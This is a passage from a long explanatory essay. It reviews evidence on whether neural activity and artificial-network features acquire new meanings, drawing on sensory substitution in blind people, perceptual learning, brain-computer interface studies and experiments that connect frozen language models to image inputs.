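The before-and-after comparison makes it likely that training changed something, even though only 4 of the 13 blind people felt the effect. But it may not have changed the meaning of activity in visual cortex. The study of Braille readers proposes a multi-step pathway between touch cortex and visual cortex. If activity can travel along it in both directions, a pulse over visual cortex might excite touch cortex, which might then produce a feeling on the tongue as it always has. The experiment would then have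 revealed a new connection between two areas whose activity kept its old meaning. To rule this out, researchers would need to suppress touch cortex during the pulse and see whether the feeling remains.

### Seven people who saw flashes

Ortiz, Poch and colleagues (2011), in *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, obtained an apparently opposite result. They pressed vertical, horizontal and slanted lines of pins against the palms of 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people for an hour a day, five days a week, over three months. They used no camera, and the participants had to keep their hands still. All the groups got better at detecting the lines and telling their directions apart.

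In the last three weeks, seven of the blind participants reported flashes of light. These grew into lines that matched the direction of the pins in almost every case. One participant said she saw the line but no longer felt it. Scalp recordings suggested that touch now activated visual cortex in these seven, but not in the other 11 blind participants or the sighted ones.

In Hurley and Noë's terms this is dominance, because activity in visual cortex felt visual although it came from the hand. It also fits their prediction that passive stimulation leads to dominance. A simpler explanation is that the seven participants who experienced flashes had once been able to see, and their visual cortex still produced the same kind of experience as before. None of the four participants blind from birth was among the seven, but the numbers are so small that this is weak support. If the flashes were unrelated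 to earlier sight, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance of this result.

To these participants the activity felt like light, but it carried information about the direction of a line of pins on the palm. Someone who used it to report that direction was using it correctly, although no light was present. The activity seems to have gained a new meaning and kept its old feel. The only evidence about the feel is the seven participants' reports, and four of those participants could still perceive a little light.

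### Five days in a blindfold

If visual cortex can respond to touch only after years of blindness, new nerve fibres may have grown to make this possible. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues (2008) tested whether it can respond sooner. They gave 47 sighted people five days of Braille lessons, four to six hours a day, along with two hours of games played by touch. One group wore a blindfold day and night, while the other wore one only during lessons and tests.

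Brain scans of 32 participants showed no difference between the groups on the first or third day. On the fifth, touch activated visual cortex more strongly in the people who had been blindfolded throughout. A day after they took the blindfolds off, the difference had almost gone. The other 15 participants received magnetic stimulation of visual cortex while they tried to tell Braille characters apart:

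| Group | Errors before stimulation, day 5 | Errors after stimulation, day 5 | Errors before stimulation, day 6 | Errors after stimulation, day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfolded throughout | 21% | 29% | 23% | 18% |
| Blindfolded for lessons and tests | 27% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

Only the increase from 21 to 29 per cent was statistically significant. It suggests that the blindfolded group was using its visual cortex to read Braille on the fifth day and had stopped by the sixth. Merabet and colleagues conclude that the blindfold uncovered existing connections, because five days is too short for many new ones to form.

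This is some of the best evidence that a nearly fixed carrier can acquire a new function. On the fifth day, activity in visual cortex met Harding's conditions for both information and use, though only barely, because the groups were small. The evidence doesn't show that the old meaning disappeared. Most of the blindfolded people had vivid visual hallucinations of people and objects early in the week, so their visual cortex evidently could still support visual experience. They also had no trouble recognising what they saw once the blindfolds were off, apart from a short period of adjustment.

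### A response that nothing seems to use

A man known as S shows why the test for use matters. He lost most of his vision after the age of six but can still read very large print by eye, and he reads Braille at 110 words a minute. Silson, Gouws and colleagues, including S himself, confirmed an earlier finding that the part of S's visual cortex for the centre of the visual field responds more strongly to Braille than to visual patterns (*In a case of longstanding low vision regions of visual cortex*, 2022). In three sighted people, the same part responded more strongly to visual patterns.

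They then disrupted different areas while S tried to identify Braille letters. Pulses over the touch cortex lowered his accuracy by 43 percentage points. Pulses over the part of visual cortex that responded to Braille lowered it by about 3 points, or one letter out of 30. The sighted participants showed much the same pattern.

The activity therefore carries information about touch, but this task produced no evidence that S uses it. If correlation were enough for representation, the area would now represent Braille dots, but this evidence does not meet Harding's conditions. The review *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* describes a possible source for such activity. In people who have lost the centre of their vision through disease, touch activates the unused part of visual cortex when they have a task to do, but not when they are merely touched. The signals may come from areas that direct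 attention to the task.

The finding is limited because S is one person and identifying four letters is simpler than reading a page. Silson and colleagues also mention that most of their pulses may have come too early, because a previous study of Braille reading found the strongest effects 120 to 220 milliseconds after the touch.

### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer argue that large-scale reorganisation of the cortex does not happen at any age. They would count an area as reorganised if it received a new input, performed a computation that it doesn't perform in a typical brain, and affected behaviour by doing so. They think the famous cases fail at least one of these conditions, usually because the area already had the relevant input or ability.

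One of their examples is a study of mice, whose cortex has a separate patch for each whisker. After experimenters destroyed one patch, no new cells in the neighbouring patches began responding to its whisker, though many researchers would have expected them to. Some neighbouring cells had always responded to that whisker, and they began to respond more strongly, but only after the experimenters had plucked all the other whiskers. A map that showed only the whisker that each patch responded to most strongly might have made this look like a takeover.

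Deaf cats are a harder case because they are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. When researchers cooled an area of auditory cortex that hearing cats use to locate sounds, the advantage disappeared. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where signals from the ears first arrive, made no significant difference. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the area locates things whichever sense supplies the information. They draw the same conclusion about blind people, in whom an area that normally responds to the sight of bodies responds to bodies explored by touch.

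If they are right, the label "auditory" was too narrow. Researchers gave it to the cats' area because they had tested the area with sounds, just as the researcher who tested a feature on riding-school pictures called it "horse" before she saw how it responded to zebras. If activity there meant "something over to the left" all along, it means the same in a deaf cat, though sight now triggers it instead of sound. Experimenters have found that some cells in the localisation areas of hearing cats also respond to sights, though fewer than in deaf cats, which supports the broader label.

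Some children born with dense cataracts who had surgery as late as age 12 could see something immediately afterward, and they were susceptible to visual illusions that depend on perspective. This would be surprising if touch or hearing had taken over their visual cortex, but less so if the area had acquired an additional meaning and kept its original one.

Makin and Krakauer's definition also limits what their conclusion implies about meaning, because a carrier's meaning can change while its computation stays the same. In Dennett's example, the drinks machine works the same way in Panama as in the United States, but its accepting state stands for a different coin. So even if each area of cortex always performs the same operation, what its activity stands for may still depend on what it is connected to.

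Others disagree about the facts. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* (2016) followed sighted adults through a nine-month Braille course. Afterwards, magnetic stimulation of the visual word form area, which normally helps people recognise printed words, made nine of them less accurate at reading Braille words by touch. This area was therefore doing something useful, unlike S's visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer cite the same study in support of their view, because the area dealt with written words both before and after the course. Both readings are reasonable, because the study found a new input that affects behaviour but no new computation.

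Makin and Krakauer also distrust much of the evidence from magnetic stimulation, because its effects spread beyond the target. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes a blind expert reader who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides. That objection does not apply to her case, but it is a single case, and a stroke can also cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area.

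Qin and Yu (2013), in *Neural Pathways Conveying Novisual Information to the Visual Cortex*, think each side may be right about a different piece of cortex, though the pieces are only millimetres apart. In sighted people, the front part of a motion-detecting area responds to movement they see or feel, while the back part responds only to movement they see. In people blind from early life, the whole area responds to movement on the skin. The front part fits Makin and Krakauer's account, and the back part is a better candidate for a changed meaning. However, the evidence for that change comes from comparing blind people with sighted people. Nobody recorded from the back part in the same person before and after it began to respond to touch.

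## Perceptual learning: changed features or a changed reading of them

Before-and-after recordings do exist for a milder change called perceptual learning, which *Current directions in visual perceptual learning* defines as better performance on ordinary perceptual tasks after practice or training. For example, a stable hand who watches horses trot every day for a year may come to see at a glance that one is slightly lame.

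She has learned more than a fact or a name. Anyone can learn in a minute that a horse with a sore front leg raises its head as that leg lands, and still miss it when the next lame horse trots past. Knowing that vets call the movement a "head nod" doesn't make it easier to see. Perceptual learning is also often narrower than factual knowledge. People who have practised on a pattern in one orientation, or in one part of the visual field, often lose much of their advantage when experimenters rotate or move the pattern.

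The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Perceptual Learning* distinguishes perceptual learning from motor and cognitive learning by a change in the perceptual system itself. As evidence, it cites changes in processing within 170 milliseconds of a stimulus appearing. But that definition assumes an answer to a disputed question, because practice might instead change how later stages use the perceptual system's output.

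### Two explanations for the same improvement

*Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning* calls the rival explanations retuning and reweighting. If practice retunes the sensory features, they respond differently to the same scene. If it reweights them, they respond as before, but the readout combines them differently. For features with activations *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the readout computes

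*D* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

and bases its decision on whether *D* exceeds some threshold.

Suppose the stable hand's judgement depends on two features, which researchers often call channels. One tracks how much the horse's head bobs and the other how slowly it moves. She judges a horse lame if *D* is above 5. As a beginner, she gives each channel a weight of 0.5. After a year of hearing from the vet which horses were lame, she gives bobbing a weight of 0.9 and slowness a weight of 0.1.

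| Horse | Bobbing channel | Slowness channel | *D* before practice | *D* after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired but sound | 3 | 8 | 5.5 ("lame") | 3.5 ("sound") |
| Slightly lame | 7 | 2 | 4.5 ("sound") | 6.5 ("lame") |

Both verdicts reverse, and both are now right, although neither channel responds any differently to either horse.

Retuning could have had the same result. If the weights had stayed at 0.5 while the bobbing channel came to respond 1.8 times as strongly and the slowness channel only a fifth as strongly, *D* would be the same for every horse. Her verdicts on lameness therefore can't distinguish the two changes, but her performance on other tasks might. A weaker slowness channel could make her worse at judging speed, whereas new weights in the lameness readout would not.

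Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, describe this as a dilemma for retuning, because early vision has to stay reliable for everything else an animal does. But many researchers have found changes in sensory areas after training, which is a difficulty for reweighting.

### Recordings from animals in training

The psychologists Barbara Dosher and Zhong-Lin Lu developed a reweighting theory in the late 1990s. In 2005, they and Alexander Petrov tested it with a computer model in which simulated orientation detectors stayed fixed and only the connections to a decision unit changed. These connections followed a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. The model reproduced people's improvement at judging the tilt of a pattern, and the drop in their accuracy each time the experimenters changed the background.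 Reweighting is therefore enough to explain these results, though the fit doesn't establish that the brain works this way.

Later models share the basic idea. *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity* lists several influential ones and classes them all as reweighting models. The model in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* learns without a teacher, using the observer's own confidence as a reward to adjust the weights from orientation detectors to decision units.

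In 2008, Chi-Tat Law and Joshua Gold looked for the change in the brain. They trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and recorded from a sensory area that responds to motion and from an area involved in turning such judgements into eye movements. As the monkeys improved, responses in the decision-related area changed, while the sensory area's responses to motion stayed much the same. But activity in the sensory area became a better predictor of the monkeys' choices, as one would expect if training had made the readout rely more on the more informative neurons.

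Other experiments found changes in the sensory areas. *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer* cites recordings from monkeys in which training sharpened the orientation tuning of neurons in primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. In *Perceptual learning of simple stimuli modifies stimulus representations in posterior inferior temporal cortex* (2014), Adab, Popivanov and colleagues recall their earlier finding that practice at judging the orientation of noisy stripes made single neurons in area V4, a middle stage, better at distinguishing the trained patterns. They then found changes in a later visual area too.

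Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests how both sets of findings could be right. They implanted a grid of 48 electrodes in V4 in each of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw two patches of short bars for half a second. Some of the bars in one patch lined up to form a contour, and the monkeys looked towards that side to report where it was. Their accuracy rose over 15 days of training. When the experimenters then rotated the contour by 90 degrees, accuracy fell at once to about its starting level.

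In the first 95 milliseconds after the patches appeared, V4 activity revealed the contour poorly, and training did not improve this. After that, the difference between V4's responses to contour and noise grew with training, and most of this gain disappeared when the contour was rotated. The gain was also widespread. In one monkey, sensitivity rose by about 60 per cent at sites that preferred orientations near the contour's and by about 55 per cent at sites that preferred other orientations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If training had retuned only the neurons suited to the contour, the first group of sites should have gained much more.

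Guo and colleagues conclude that higher areas did the learning and sent broad signals back to V4, where the stable early responses determined when those signals had an effect. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not block the returning signals to see whether the improvement vanished. The early contour signal was also so weak that a small improvement in it would have been hard to detect.

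V4's activity averaged over the whole half-second would suggest that training changed its features, while the first 95 milliseconds of activity in the same neurons would suggest that it didn't. Such averaging may explain some of the earlier reports of changed sensory areas, but identifying which ones requires recordings that separate early from late activity.

The answer also depends on which stage one calls the feature. The stable hand's *D* is a readout of two channels, but it is also a feature for whatever acts on her verdict, and practice has changed what activates it. It used to rise as much for slow horses as for bobbing heads, and now it rises mostly for bobbing heads. Similarly, *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity in the naturalistic domain* reports that training people to sort skin lesions into diagnostic categories changed how similar the lesions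 looked to them. The paper treats this as a change in perception rather than in decision-making, because it regards early visual activity as only an input to the representations that matter for perception.

### When the experimenter writes the readout

It is also hard to locate what changes when people adapt to goggles. A person who throws balls at a target through prisms that shift her view to the right will miss to the right at first, but usually begins to hit it within a few dozen throws. When she takes the prisms off, she misses to the left. This after-effect is evidence that she was not just aiming to one side on purpose. But as with goggles that swap left and right, it does not show what practice changed, because nobody can inspect the weights in her brain.

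In a brain–computer interface, electrodes record the activity of some neurons, and a computer uses a formula, called the readout, to turn that activity into the movement of a cursor on a screen. Researchers know the readout's weights because they choose them, and they can replace the readout in the middle of a session.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues did this in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014) with two monkeys that moved a cursor to eight targets using activity from 85 to 91 recording channels in the motor cortex. Activity on the channels tended to rise and fall together, so ten directions captured most of the shared variation. The computer measured the activity along these directions, then turned the ten numbers into a horizontal and a vertical speed.

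Once a monkey could control the cursor well, the researchers changed one of these steps. In some sessions they kept the ten directions but changed what each did to the cursor, like swapping the wires from units 12 and 13 in the horse-and-rider gate. The monkey could then succeed by using familiar patterns of activity for different movements. In other sessions they changed how the recording channels fed into the ten directions, so success required combinations of activity that these neurons did not normally produce. In a news release from NICHD, a US health institute, Sadtler compared the switch to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand.

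The monkeys generally regained good control in the 42 sessions that called for familiar patterns and learned much less in the 54 that called for unfamiliar ones. When the researchers restored the original mapping, the monkeys were briefly worse at it after the first kind of session but not after the second. This after-effect, similar to the one prisms produce, suggests that the monkeys had really learned something only in the sessions with familiar patterns. Sadtler and colleagues had matched the two kinds of change for how much they disrupted control at the start and how far single neurons would have to alter their preferred directions, so neither factor explains the difference.

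Monkeys could still have relearned the task in several ways without leaving the familiar ten directions. Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, analysed 48 sessions with three monkeys to find out which they used. One session went like this:

| Stage | Targets reached | Average time to reach a target |
|---|---|---|
| Original mapping | 100% | 0.88 s |
| First 50 trials with the new mapping | 18% | 3.73 s |
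| Best 50 trials with the new mapping | 100% | 1.88 s |

The monkey reached every target again but took about twice as long as before. It could have moved the cursor faster by producing stronger activity along the directions that now had the most effect, but that would have required new patterns. Golub and colleagues looked for new patterns by measuring how far each pattern produced after learning lay from the nearest ones produced before. Across all movements, the set of patterns had hardly changed, but a pattern that used to accompany an attempt to move one way now accompanied an attempt to move another. Golub and colleagues call this reassociation. A model restricted to the old patterns also predicted the monkeys' incomplete recovery.

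The monkeys might not have tried hard enough to produce new patterns. In *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary on the experiment, Galgali and Mante accept that nobody can rule this out completely, but point out that the monkeys found the most accurate ways of reusing the patterns they had. The limit may also be temporary. The monkeys had only an hour or two to learn in each session, but with a few weeks of practice, monkeys can learn even randomly constructed mappings. Golub and colleagues saw slight signs that the set of patterns was beginning to shift in a useful direction.

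Results from people are mixed. Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex*, found that neurons in a human parietal area could compensate for a changed mapping, but not when this required new patterns of activity. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* reports that people's brain activity changed shape and became easier for the computer to classify when the computer's readout stayed fixed, but not when the readout kept adjusting to the user. Those recordings came from the scalp, where each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons, so they do not directly contradict the findings about small groups of cells. They suggest that whichever side of the interface is free to change may do most of the adapting.

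Neural activity can also change without visibly affecting performance on a task. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that after animals learned a new mapping, they performed a familiar task as well as before, but their neural activity during it was better suited to the new mapping. This is possible because different channel values can give the same weighted sum. With the stable hand's original weights, channel values of 3 and 8 give 5.5, and so do 5 and 6. Steady performance is therefore weak evidence that the underlying features have stayed the same.

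### Whether a new readout gives an old pattern a new meaning

In everyday learning, changes in the readout and in the activity that feeds it tend to happen together, but the interface separates them. Suppose a monkey produces a certain pattern of activity when the target is on the left, and a new mapping makes that pattern move the cursor up. After an hour's practice, the monkey produces the pattern when the target is above the cursor. The last three columns give the pattern's meaning at each stage according to three of the accounts of content.

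| Stage | Target when the pattern occurs | What the pattern does | Information | Use | Teleosemantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mapping | Left | Moves the cursor left | "Left" | "Left" | "Left" |
| New mapping, before learning | Left | Moves the cursor up | "Left" | "Up" | "Left" |
| New mapping, after learning | Above | Moves the cursor up | "Up" | "Up" | "Up" |

The accounts differ only on the middle row, where the readout has changed but the monkey's behaviour has not. On a use account, the monkey is now sending the wrong instruction. On a teleosemantic account, the pattern has failed to perform the function it acquired through earlier practice, which was to move the cursor left.

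The case for a new meaning is weaker in the stable hand's example, even if a channel's meaning depends on how it is used. Raising the weight on bobbing from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it stronger evidence, but still evidence of lameness. If the weight had become negative, so that bobbing counted against lameness, the channel would have a new use in this task. Other readouts may use the same channel, though, perhaps to detect when a horse is nodding at a fly, and those uses would be unchanged.

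Teleosemantic accounts disagree about whether her channels changed meaning, because the vet's feedback selected the weights and not the channels. On Millikan's account, a readout with a new record of success could give a channel a new meaning, while on Neander's, the new weights don't change what the channel means.

For *D*, the conclusions of the information and use accounts are reversed. Practice changed what activates *D*, so on an information account its meaning has shifted from a mixture of bobbing and slowness towards bobbing alone. Practice did not change its effect, since the stable hand still calls the vet whenever *D* goes above 5. On a use account, *D* therefore meant "lame" all along and has become more accurate.

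## Trained networks given new inputs, new tasks or further training

Artificial networks allow better controlled experiments than brains do, because the researcher knows which parts of the system changed. She can freeze a network, leaving its weights unchanged, then connect it to a new source of input and record every unit. She can also resume its training.

### Pictures for a language model that has only read text

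A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before passing it through its layers. The layers accept any list of the right length, whether or not it came from a token. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, used this to give pictures to a model with seven billion weights, trained only on text. They froze the model and used about three million captioned pictures to train a separate image network, which turned each picture into two embeddings. Training adjusted the image network so that the frozen model gave the right caption a higher probability.

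The system then answered 29.5 per cent of questions about new pictures correctly, although its training had included no such questions. A control version that received only black pictures still got 26.2 per cent, because many questions have predictable answers. Seeing the pictures therefore added only about three points. In a hand-picked example, a user showed the system an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and the system named the Wright brothers. The training captions used general words in place of names, so that fact must have come from the text the model had read earlier.

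Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, froze the image network as well. They trained only an adapter between the two networks, a single table of weights that turned image features into embeddings by multiplying and adding. Even BEIT, an image network trained without any words, could convey whether an animal was large or small, but it was worse at conveying whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant. Image networks trained with category names or captions did better at this.

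In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for the units responsible in the language model connected to BEIT. Unit 2019 in layer 14 was active for the parts of pictures that showed horses, and its activity raised the probability of words such as "horses", "ponies" and "ridden". To test whether such units mattered, the researchers switched off the 6,400 units that seemed to contribute most to the main noun in each caption, about 1.4 per cent of the units of that kind. This lowered the noun's probability by 80 per cent on average, while switching off 6,400 random units in the same layers made little difference.

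Training the adapter did not change unit 2019 or the weights that lead from it to the next word. On a use account, the unit's meaning therefore stayed the same, and horses in photographs became a new way to activate it. On an information account, the unit gained meaning, because its activity now indicates what a photograph shows as well as what a text is about. The use account seems to describe the case better. Training adjusted the adapter according to how well the frozen model's words fitted each picture, which rewarded activating the horse unit in its existing role. Deroy and Auvray gave a similar account of sensory substitution, comparing it to learning to read. *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* (2024) likewise concludes that, when the language model stays frozen, adapters in general learn to draw on knowledge already in it.

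A record of which sentences activate unit 2019 would strengthen the evidence, because the words a unit promotes may not match what activates it, as with the "war" feature.

### Old tools and old labels

Schwettmann and colleagues also tried to read the adapter's output embeddings by finding the nearest tokens in the model's vocabulary. These tokens fitted the pictures no better than tokens near random vectors did. The researchers concluded that the adapter's output had no readable meaning and that the translation into language happened deeper in the model.

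*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that this verdict depends on what the embeddings are compared with. The study compared them with the activity that words produce inside the language model when they occur in sentences, rather than with isolated tokens. The sentences came from three million picture captions. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest matches for each piece of a picture fitted it. Averaged over 15 models, 68 per cent of the pieces had a fitting match, against 32 per cent for the older comparison with vocabulary entries and 24 per cent for a method that uses the model's output weights. Embeddings fresh from the adapter most resembled text that had passed through several layers, typically 8 to 16, which explains why comparing them with unprocessed words had worked badly.

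In this case the better method changed only the labels. The improvement may come partly from the choice of captions, since every candidate came from a description of a picture, while the older methods also searched word fragments. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) raises another problem with the method based on output weights, which cannot show whether the adapter supplied a meaning or the language model added it later.

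Labels for text features do not automatically fit pictures either. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) fed pictures through an adapter to a frozen language model whose features already had labels based on text. They then retrained the adapter with an extra penalty that applied when a sparse autoencoder trained only on text failed to reconstruct the model's activity in response to a picture. The labels of the most active features then matched something in the picture about three times as often. Subtracting a feature's direction at the right place in a picture could make the model stop mentioning an object, and adding another could replace a dog with a cat in its description.

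When a label doesn't fit, researchers usually correct it. Kravets and colleagues instead kept the labels and the language model, and changed the inputs until more of the labels were true. The training penalty did not use the labels, so the improvement is good evidence that some text features can apply to pictures too. The improvement required training, however. Without the penalty, activity caused by pictures came to resemble activity caused by text in the later layers of Gemma models, but not in a Llama model.

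### Patches that describe the rest of the picture

A vision transformer, a common kind of image network, divides a picture into squares called patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer updates each list using information from the others. When training rewards the network only for matching whole pictures with whole captions, as it does for a network called CLIP, the list for a patch of sky does not have to keep describing the sky. It can store information about a horse below the patch instead.

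Kravets and colleagues tested how often this happens. For each picture, they took strongly active features whose labels named an object in it, and checked whether the patch that most activated each feature lay inside a box drawn around that object. With their smallest language model, the patch was inside the box 93 per cent of the time for DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, but only 20 per cent of the time for CLIP. In one picture, CLIP's strongest "cat" patch was nowhere near the cat. Patches chosen at random would do as well as CLIP's if the boxes covered a fifth of the picture on average.

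The list for a background patch may therefore represent something elsewhere in the scene. The mistaken label here is the unwritten assumption that a list describes whatever is at its position. It is harder to tell whether the meaning also changed. Each list starts with information about its own square, so its content shifts from layer to layer, but so do the numbers that carry it. To find out whether the final list once described the sky and lost that meaning in training, researchers would need copies of CLIP saved at earlier stages. They would also need to alter the "cat" activity in the background patch and check whether the model's answers get worse, because the activity could be a by-product that the model doesn't use.

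### A frozen network given a different job

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) adapted GPT-2, a language model, to tasks unrelated to language: classifying photographs, evaluating arithmetic expressions and sorting proteins. They retrained only its input and output layers and some small adjustments in between, less than a thousandth of its weights, and froze the rest. They reported that it did about as well as networks trained in full for each task.

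That result did not last long. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with many different learning rates, which set how far each step of training moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had mostly used a single rate, one that happened to suit the frozen networks. With the best rate for each network, the percentages of correct answers were as follows:

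| Network | Arithmetic expressions | Handwritten digits | Photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Weights from text, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random weights, all retrained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Weights from text, all retrained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Training on text helped the frozen network, but the first row matters more for the question of meaning. A frozen network with random weights scored 61.8 per cent at sorting photographs into ten categories, where guessing would score 10 per cent. No earlier training had given its internal patterns a function. Once the new input and output layers had been trained, those patterns must have carried information about the photographs that the output layer used. This is a clear case of fixed machinery acquiring meaning, at least on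 accounts that rely on information and use. It also makes the second row harder to interpret, because a network can be useful for photographs without its text features having kept their old meanings.

More recent papers disagree about what carries over when researchers retrain language weights for vision. *Better Together* (2025) found that an image classifier that started from BERT's weights did better than one trained from scratch, and credits the language model's semantic knowledge. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) found that direct reuse is not guaranteed to work, and that training first on pictures with random labels helps. Because random labels carry no information about what the pictures show, that stage can't teach the network what its features should stand for, so some of the benefit probably comes from more general properties of the weights.

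### Comparing features before and after further training

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, retrained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast time series such as hourly measurements. They divided the possible values into 1,024 ranges and assigned each range to a vocabulary entry that had previously stood for a piece of text. The designers' decision settled what these entries now meant, as it did for the "height" column in the stable register, because the designers controlled when each entry appeared, but they did not have this control over the model's internal features.

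A network with the same layout but random starting weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the retrained language model to forecast equally well. Before the retraining, a single weighted sum of the language model's activity, computed at each word of an encyclopedia article, could already trace curves that resembled real time series. Across 1,920 texts, these curves matched 686 different series, compared with 54 when the network had random weights.

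To see which features survived, Roger and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two networks and gives each feature a separate direction in each network. Some features linked a pattern in the series to a type of text:

| What activated the feature in time series | What activated it in encyclopedia text |
|---|---|
| Sudden jumps and plateaus | Measurements and unit conversions |
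| Periods of volatility | Accounts of tropical cyclones |
| Isolated spikes | Naval battles with times of day |
| Missing values | Unknown words and incomplete references |

The last pair is the most convincing, since "something is missing here" describes both columns. The pairing of volatility with cyclones may be an illusion of the kind that Bolukbasi and colleagues described, especially as the researchers had ranked features by how readily they responded to both kinds of input. Roger and colleagues call the transfer "geometric rather than semantic", meaning that the network mainly reuses a way of arranging sequences, with their repetitions and trends. On that view, the text label "unit conversion" was too narrow for a feature that had always represented sudden jumps.

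Other features disappeared during retraining. When the retrained model read text, its activity effectively spread over about 25 directions, down from about 165 in the original model, and it predicted text less well. A feature label that was accurate for the original model may therefore correspond to nothing in the retrained one.

The method used to compare networks can also make an old feature look new. Some crosscoders keep the number of active features low by penalising each feature's strength. Suppose a "horse" feature has a true strength of 0.1 before further training and 1 afterwards, and the penalty is 0.3 times the strength the crosscoder assigns. For the later network, the total of squared error and penalty is lowest at a strength of 0.85. For the earlier one it is lowest at zero, because assigning any strength to such a weak feature would add more penalty than it removes error. Training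 then appears to have created the feature, although it only strengthened it. Roger and colleagues avoided this by limiting the number of active features instead, but they used one shared encoder for both networks, which makes features common to both easier to find. A feature that has only rotated can also look new, so evidence of a changed meaning has to include what the feature responds to and what it does, as well as its direction.

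### Do networks share a picture of the world?

If networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text develop similar features independently, that would explain why such a simple adapter can join them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that they do. The paper found that as vision and language models grow, their measures of which items are similar match more closely. For example, a vision model represents a photograph of a horse as closer to one of a donkey than to one of a car, and a language model represents the captions with the same relations. The paper suggested that all such networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

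Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of this agreement comes from how researchers measure it. One popular score, called CKA, is based on how strongly each unit in one network varies with each unit in the other. Two unrelated units will still show some correlation by chance in a limited sample. For networks with *d*₁ and *d*₂ units and *n* pairs of pictures and captions, with the activations scaled to equal variance, the expected sum of these squared chance covariances is

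*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1).

Larger networks look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that pictures and captions no longer belong together, then repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. A score counts only to the extent that it exceeds a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely reach:

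corrected score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

If the raw score is 0.40 and τ is 0.35, the corrected score is only about 0.08. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Scores based only on which items are nearest neighbours hardly changed, and their correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They therefore replace the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker, "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement or the distances.

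Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Both studies looked for each item's ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 items. In a collection that small, a horse's nearest neighbours may be any other animals. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. The share of neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, while pairs of models of the same kind still shared a third or more. In the larger collection, a horse's nearest neighbours may be horses in the same pose for the vision model and captions that mention the same breed for the language model. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to a few hundred words.

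*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that some similarity between language models exists before training. Untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, and trained ones scored 0.612. The chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe might inflate both scores, but either way a high score is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

Coarse agreement fits the finding that BEIT conveyed an animal's size to a language model more reliably than its species. Shared structure probably makes the adapter's task easier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the adapter also learns from captions that describe each picture, and image networks that had themselves learned from words conveyed the finer distinctions best.

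Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even perfectly matching structure would not settle what the features mean. Suppose two engineers train different networks on the same horse photographs, which have source tags in the corner. Both networks might learn to detect the tags and arrange their features in exactly the same way, but this would be no reason to think that either has a feature for horses. Landau and Keren conclude that the hypothesis needs an account of what the shared features do in particular tasks and which later parts of the network use them. They also take the reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues to show that larger networks contain more accidental correlations between activations and properties of the world. The reanalysis doesn't show this, because its result concerns the similarity of two networks, but the main objection doesn't depend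 on it.

### How far the analogy with brains holds

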